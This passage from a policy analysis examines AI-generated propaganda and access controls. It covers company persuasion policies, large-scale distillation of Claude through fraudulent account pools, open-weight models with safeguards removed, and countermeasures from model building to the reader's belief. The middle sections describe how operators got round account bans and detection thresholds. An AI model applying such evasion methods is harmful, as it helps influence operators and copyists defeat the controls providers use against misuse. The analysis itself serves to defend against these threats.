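The framework can bind American developers, and through them anyone who wants the newest American model, but not Chinese developers. The order's threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was unusually good at persuasion but poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

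### Persuasion in the companies' own policies

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to delay or restrict a model. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, listed four: persuasion, hacking, weapons and autonomous action. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's text as just reaching "medium" for persuasion, which did not stop the release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

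Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its thresholds for restricting models have centred on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research, while its usage policy bans networks of fake accounts. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 to the abilities that can trigger extra safeguards. The term refers to the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

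OpenAI and Anthropic could ban a customer for propaganda, but they did not treat propaganda alone as a reason to hold back a model. This policy is reasonable for short posts, where a stronger model adds little, but harder to defend for long conversations, where the strongest models seem to have a larger advantage.

### Copying at industrial scale

Distillation is the most serious test of account controls so far, because those trying to get round them were well-funded AI companies. The dispute is about copying another developer's model without permission, since developers routinely distil their own. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April.

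On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about it.

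Anthropic published its own figures the same month. It named seven companies, five of which are also in the advisory. The other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime, while StepFun appears only in the advisory. Anthropic gave the number of exchanges for five of the seven. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" covers all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
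|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the two counts cover different companies and periods. Still, Anthropic had been closing accounts throughout. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

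China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique, says that some American companies have distilled Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts. The spokesperson objects more to the claim that distillation is wrong than to the claim that it happened, and does not address Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic competes with the accused companies, and outsiders cannot check its numbers.

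Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that models built this way may not keep their abilities as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That could be true of future models, which would need fresh material, but a model already trained does not get worse when Anthropic closes an account.

A propagandist can benefit from distillation done by others. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models for anyone to download. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained on its answers.

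A state that did its own distilling could also work on a far smaller scale. Stanford used 52,000 examples to train Alpaca to follow instructions. At DeepSeek's average rate in July, collecting that many would take less than an hour and a half. Detection designed to catch millions of exchanges could easily miss a project of this size.

### Why access is a weak point of control

The main objection to relying on access limits is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions with the safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The documented case is CopyCop, a network that apparently uses copies of Llama 3, which Meta cannot switch off.

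Governments have few ways to limit access to open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation, and AI companies campaigned against the idea. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but says developers who publish their models should still have to assess and reduce the risks. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. Even a complete American ban would not remove copies already on servers in other countries, such as Russia.

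The other objection is that the biggest spenders can build their own models, as Russia's Sberbank did with GigaChat 3 Ultra. Yet the Russian and Chinese operators whom OpenAI and Anthropic caught were renting American models, so losing access must cost them something. For short posts, that cost is very small, about 0.6 cents each at 2026 prices if a free model is nearly as good.

### What the limits still achieve

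The best argument for hosted models is that their owners can watch an operation while its staff are still planning it, but the owners do not always act before publication. Anthropic calls its action against the French advertising agency's network early because the network had not yet built a real audience, but the network had already published 8,913 articles. The Central African operation was on the radio every day before Anthropic closed the account.

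What companies learn about an operation can be more valuable than interrupting it, as in the Burke Institute case. A ban also stops the company from observing the operation. If the operator then moves to a downloaded model, the company has caused some inconvenience and lost a source of information.

Limits on access probably also hurt poor states and small contractors more than Russia or China, because they have fewer engineers to set up an alternative. There is little evidence for this, however. The Bangladeshi operator is among the smallest, yet it could evidently afford 29 accounts. Stop News, which may be the work of a marketing firm, also returned. The argument is stronger for languages that open-weight models write badly, though national programmes such as Singapore's are reducing the number of these.

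Controls delay access to the best systems. Mythos 5 is the clearest case, since Anthropic has found neither influence operators nor distillers using it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading hosted ones, so a company that keeps a model to itself may gain several months before others can download something similar. The delay helps people who defend computer networks, because they can repair software in the meantime. It helps less against propaganda, because voters have no equivalent repair to make.

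RANE argues that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad. If foreign customers switched to downloaded Chinese models, American companies would also detect less of the misuse.

### Acting on accounts and audiences

In a 2023 study, Goldstein and colleagues divided an influence operation into four stages: someone builds a model, the propagandist gets access to it, its text reaches people, and the text affects what they believe. They listed possible countermeasures at each stage without endorsing any of them, and concluded that there was no "silver bullet". The table shows their examples and what happens to each when the operator has its own copy of a model.

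| Stage | Countermeasure | If the operator owns the model |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Make models stick more closely to facts | Fails: the owner can retrain the model |
| Building | Plant traceable data online, so that models trained on it are easier to detect | Might work, if the builder used the data and the trace survives |
| Building | Restrict the collection of training data | Fails against a state that ignores the rules |
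| Building | Control AI chips | Can slow a new model, but hardly affects adapting or running one |
| Access | Stricter rules for users | Fails |
| Access | More caution about releasing models | Fails for models already released |
| Distribution | AI companies and social media platforms identify AI text together | Weaker: no AI company has records of the text |
| Distribution | Require proof that a real person is behind each account | Works, except where the state can supply real people |
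| Distribution | Public bodies protect their consultations from fake submissions | Works |
| Distribution | Standards that show where content came from | Works, if publishers use them and readers check |
| Belief | Teach people to judge sources | Works as well as with any other propaganda |
| Belief | Give readers AI tools that help them check claims | Works as well as with any other propaganda |

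Most of the limits that still work are in the last two stages, because platforms and readers can act on a post without knowing which model wrote it. Platforms can impose much higher costs than model owners can. Removing a 30-cent account after two posts adds about 25 times as much to the cost of each post as cutting off access to a hosted model does when a free one is nearly as good.

Requiring proof of personhood would raise the price of accounts further. The French agency's network had about 320 accounts on X. Verifying them at 50 cents each would have cost about $160, compared with $9 for generating all of the network's articles. If each account needed a real person whose cooperation cost $20, the total would be $6,400. But a state with a large workforce can use its own employees, and the government employees who posted comments for Zhanggong district could all have passed such a check.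 The requirement would also expose dissidents who have good reason to post anonymously.

Some measures taken downstream of the model cost the operator little. Judging by the Doppelgänger campaign's own bills, replacing the 32 domains the FBI seized would have cost about $900. Such seizures help mainly by making the operation public, and the Social Design Agency benefited even from the publicity.

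Protecting public bodies deserves more attention than it has received. The Emirati operator used the name of a real Sudanese organisation in its UN testimony, and Russian operators used the name of an education authority in a hoax they claimed to have played on Peruvian schools. In both cases a phone call to the real organisation could have exposed the deception, whichever model wrote the text.

Goldstein and colleagues also raised the possibility of an agreement between governments not to use language models for propaganda, with penalties for those that break it. It would have little effect unless the governments with the largest covert programmes joined, including the United States as well as Russia, China and Iran.
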